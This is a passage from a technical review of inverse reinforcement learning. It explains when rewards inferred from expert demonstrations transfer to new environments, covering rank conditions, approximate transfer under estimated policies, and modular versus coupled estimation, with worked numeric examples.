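With entropy-regularised experts, the observer has equations instead of inequalities, so the multipliers in the test can have either sign. Suppose two experts have the same reward but act in different environments. Each expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping in its own environment, so together they determine it up to changes that count as shaping in both. Such a change has no effect on behaviour in a third environment if and only if it counts as shaping there too.

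*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a condition that a computer can check. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from the earlier rank test for two experts, and M₁₂₃ the corresponding matrix for three environments. Every reward that fits the two experts leads to an optimal policy in the third environment if and only if

rank M₁₂₃ = rank M₁₂ + |S|.

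The changes that count as shaping in the first two environments form a space of dimension 2|S| − rank M₁₂, and those that count as shaping in all three form a space of dimension 3|S| − rank M₁₂₃. The condition makes these dimensions equal, so the observer would learn nothing new about the reward from the third expert's behaviour.

In the Near-or-Far example with state rewards, two experts with different discount factors showed that Far's reward is 0.1 higher than Near's. If the expert with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 gets a direct road to Far, taking it is worth 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 more than going to Near, so the expert will take it 71 per cent of the time. R(Start) is completely unknown, but this matters only if the new environment lets the expert stay at Start.

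In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a grid while the wind pushes it in a random direction. As with the seasons at the factory, no number of experts can identify the reward. But four experts with different distributions of wind directions were enough to find an optimal policy for other distributions, and further experts added nothing. Another experiment modelled a company's investment decisions with 400 states. For two companies facing different amounts of random variation in productivity, the matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The condition for transfer still held for a third company with much greater variation.

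Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider an observer who does not know what the new environment will be. They require every reward that fits the expert to give the same behaviour under all transition models close to the original, and under any level of the safety constraints. They prove that this is possible if and only if the observer knows the reward up to a constant, however small the allowed changes in the transition model are. To prove this, they find two nearby transition models for which only constant changes to the reward leave the behaviour unchanged in both.

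The results are consistent because they concern different sets of target environments. When the target is known, the remaining ambiguity in the reward only has to be shaping in that environment, but when the target could be any environment in a neighbourhood, the ambiguity has to be shaping in all of them, which is true only of constants. In the windy grid, the observer can predict behaviour under new wind distributions, but its predictions could fail if the agent gained even slight control over the wind.

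### Rewards that fit almost perfectly

These theorems assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how badly transfer can fail when the policies are only estimated. Its example has two states, A and B, and the expert gets a reward of 1 in B. In one environment, the actions don't affect the next state. In another, one action in A raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition for identifying the reward holds for every positive β.

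Suppose the observer infers the opposite reward, −1 in B. This reward fits the behaviour in the first environment perfectly and, if β is small, the behaviour in the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can leave B, an agent with the inferred reward leaves 64 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the expert.

The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with the angles between the two environments' spaces of shaping changes. If these spaces nearly coincide in some direction other than the constants, the observer needs very accurate estimates to tell which reward is right. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts yields a nearly optimal policy under any transition model. The paper also proves that a reward learned from one expert can transfer approximately when the transition model changes slightly. Exact transfer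 still requires knowing the reward up to a constant, but the approximate guarantee allows a small loss and assumes that the possible rewards are bounded.

Villin and colleagues bound the loss separately for each target environment. Their bound multiplies the error in the estimated reward by a measure of how strongly behaviour in the target depends on aspects of the reward that the demonstrations cover poorly. An estimate that is safe to use in one environment can therefore be unsafe in another.

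### Solving both environments together

An observer who has chosen one reward from the feasible set still has to estimate it from data and then plan with it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of doing this when the observer has recorded transitions from both environments but demonstrations only from the original. The new environment may have a different transition model, discount factor or weight on randomness.

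The modular method first estimates the reward, then solves the new environment's Bellman equation with that estimate held fixed. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments at once. Both are minimax methods. One part of the algorithm computes candidate values, and another finds the weighted combination of equations that those values violate most.

The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. When data is limited, any error remaining in the original environment's equations enters the modular method's new reward, and the error in the new values grows in proportion to it. In the coupled method, the first-order effects of this error cancel, leaving only higher-order effects. Errors in the estimated transitions affect both methods.

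For a finite set of candidate functions, the paper proves bounds on the error in the values and the loss of the resulting policy. The coupled method needs broader data because the records from the original environment must also cover the states and actions that the new policy will use. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the predicted advantage of the coupled method.

Both methods rely on the observer to resolve the ambiguity in the reward beforehand by assuming the average reward in each state under some reference policy, much as economists assume the payoff of an anchor action. If this assumption is wrong, more data will not correct the error.

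Suppose the factory owner chooses partly at random, and an observer assumes that repairs have a reward of 0, when repairing a worn machine actually has a reward of −0.8. The observer can still reproduce the owner's behaviour exactly by inferring rewards of 9.8 for running a good machine and 2.4 for running a worn one, instead of the true 10 and 2. If repairs then start to fail half the time, repairing a worn machine is worth 4.9 under the inferred rewards and running it for a day first is worth 4.85, so the observer would recommend the repair. Under the true rewards, repairing is worth 3.8 and running it for a day first is worth 3.9, so the owner should leave the machine worn.
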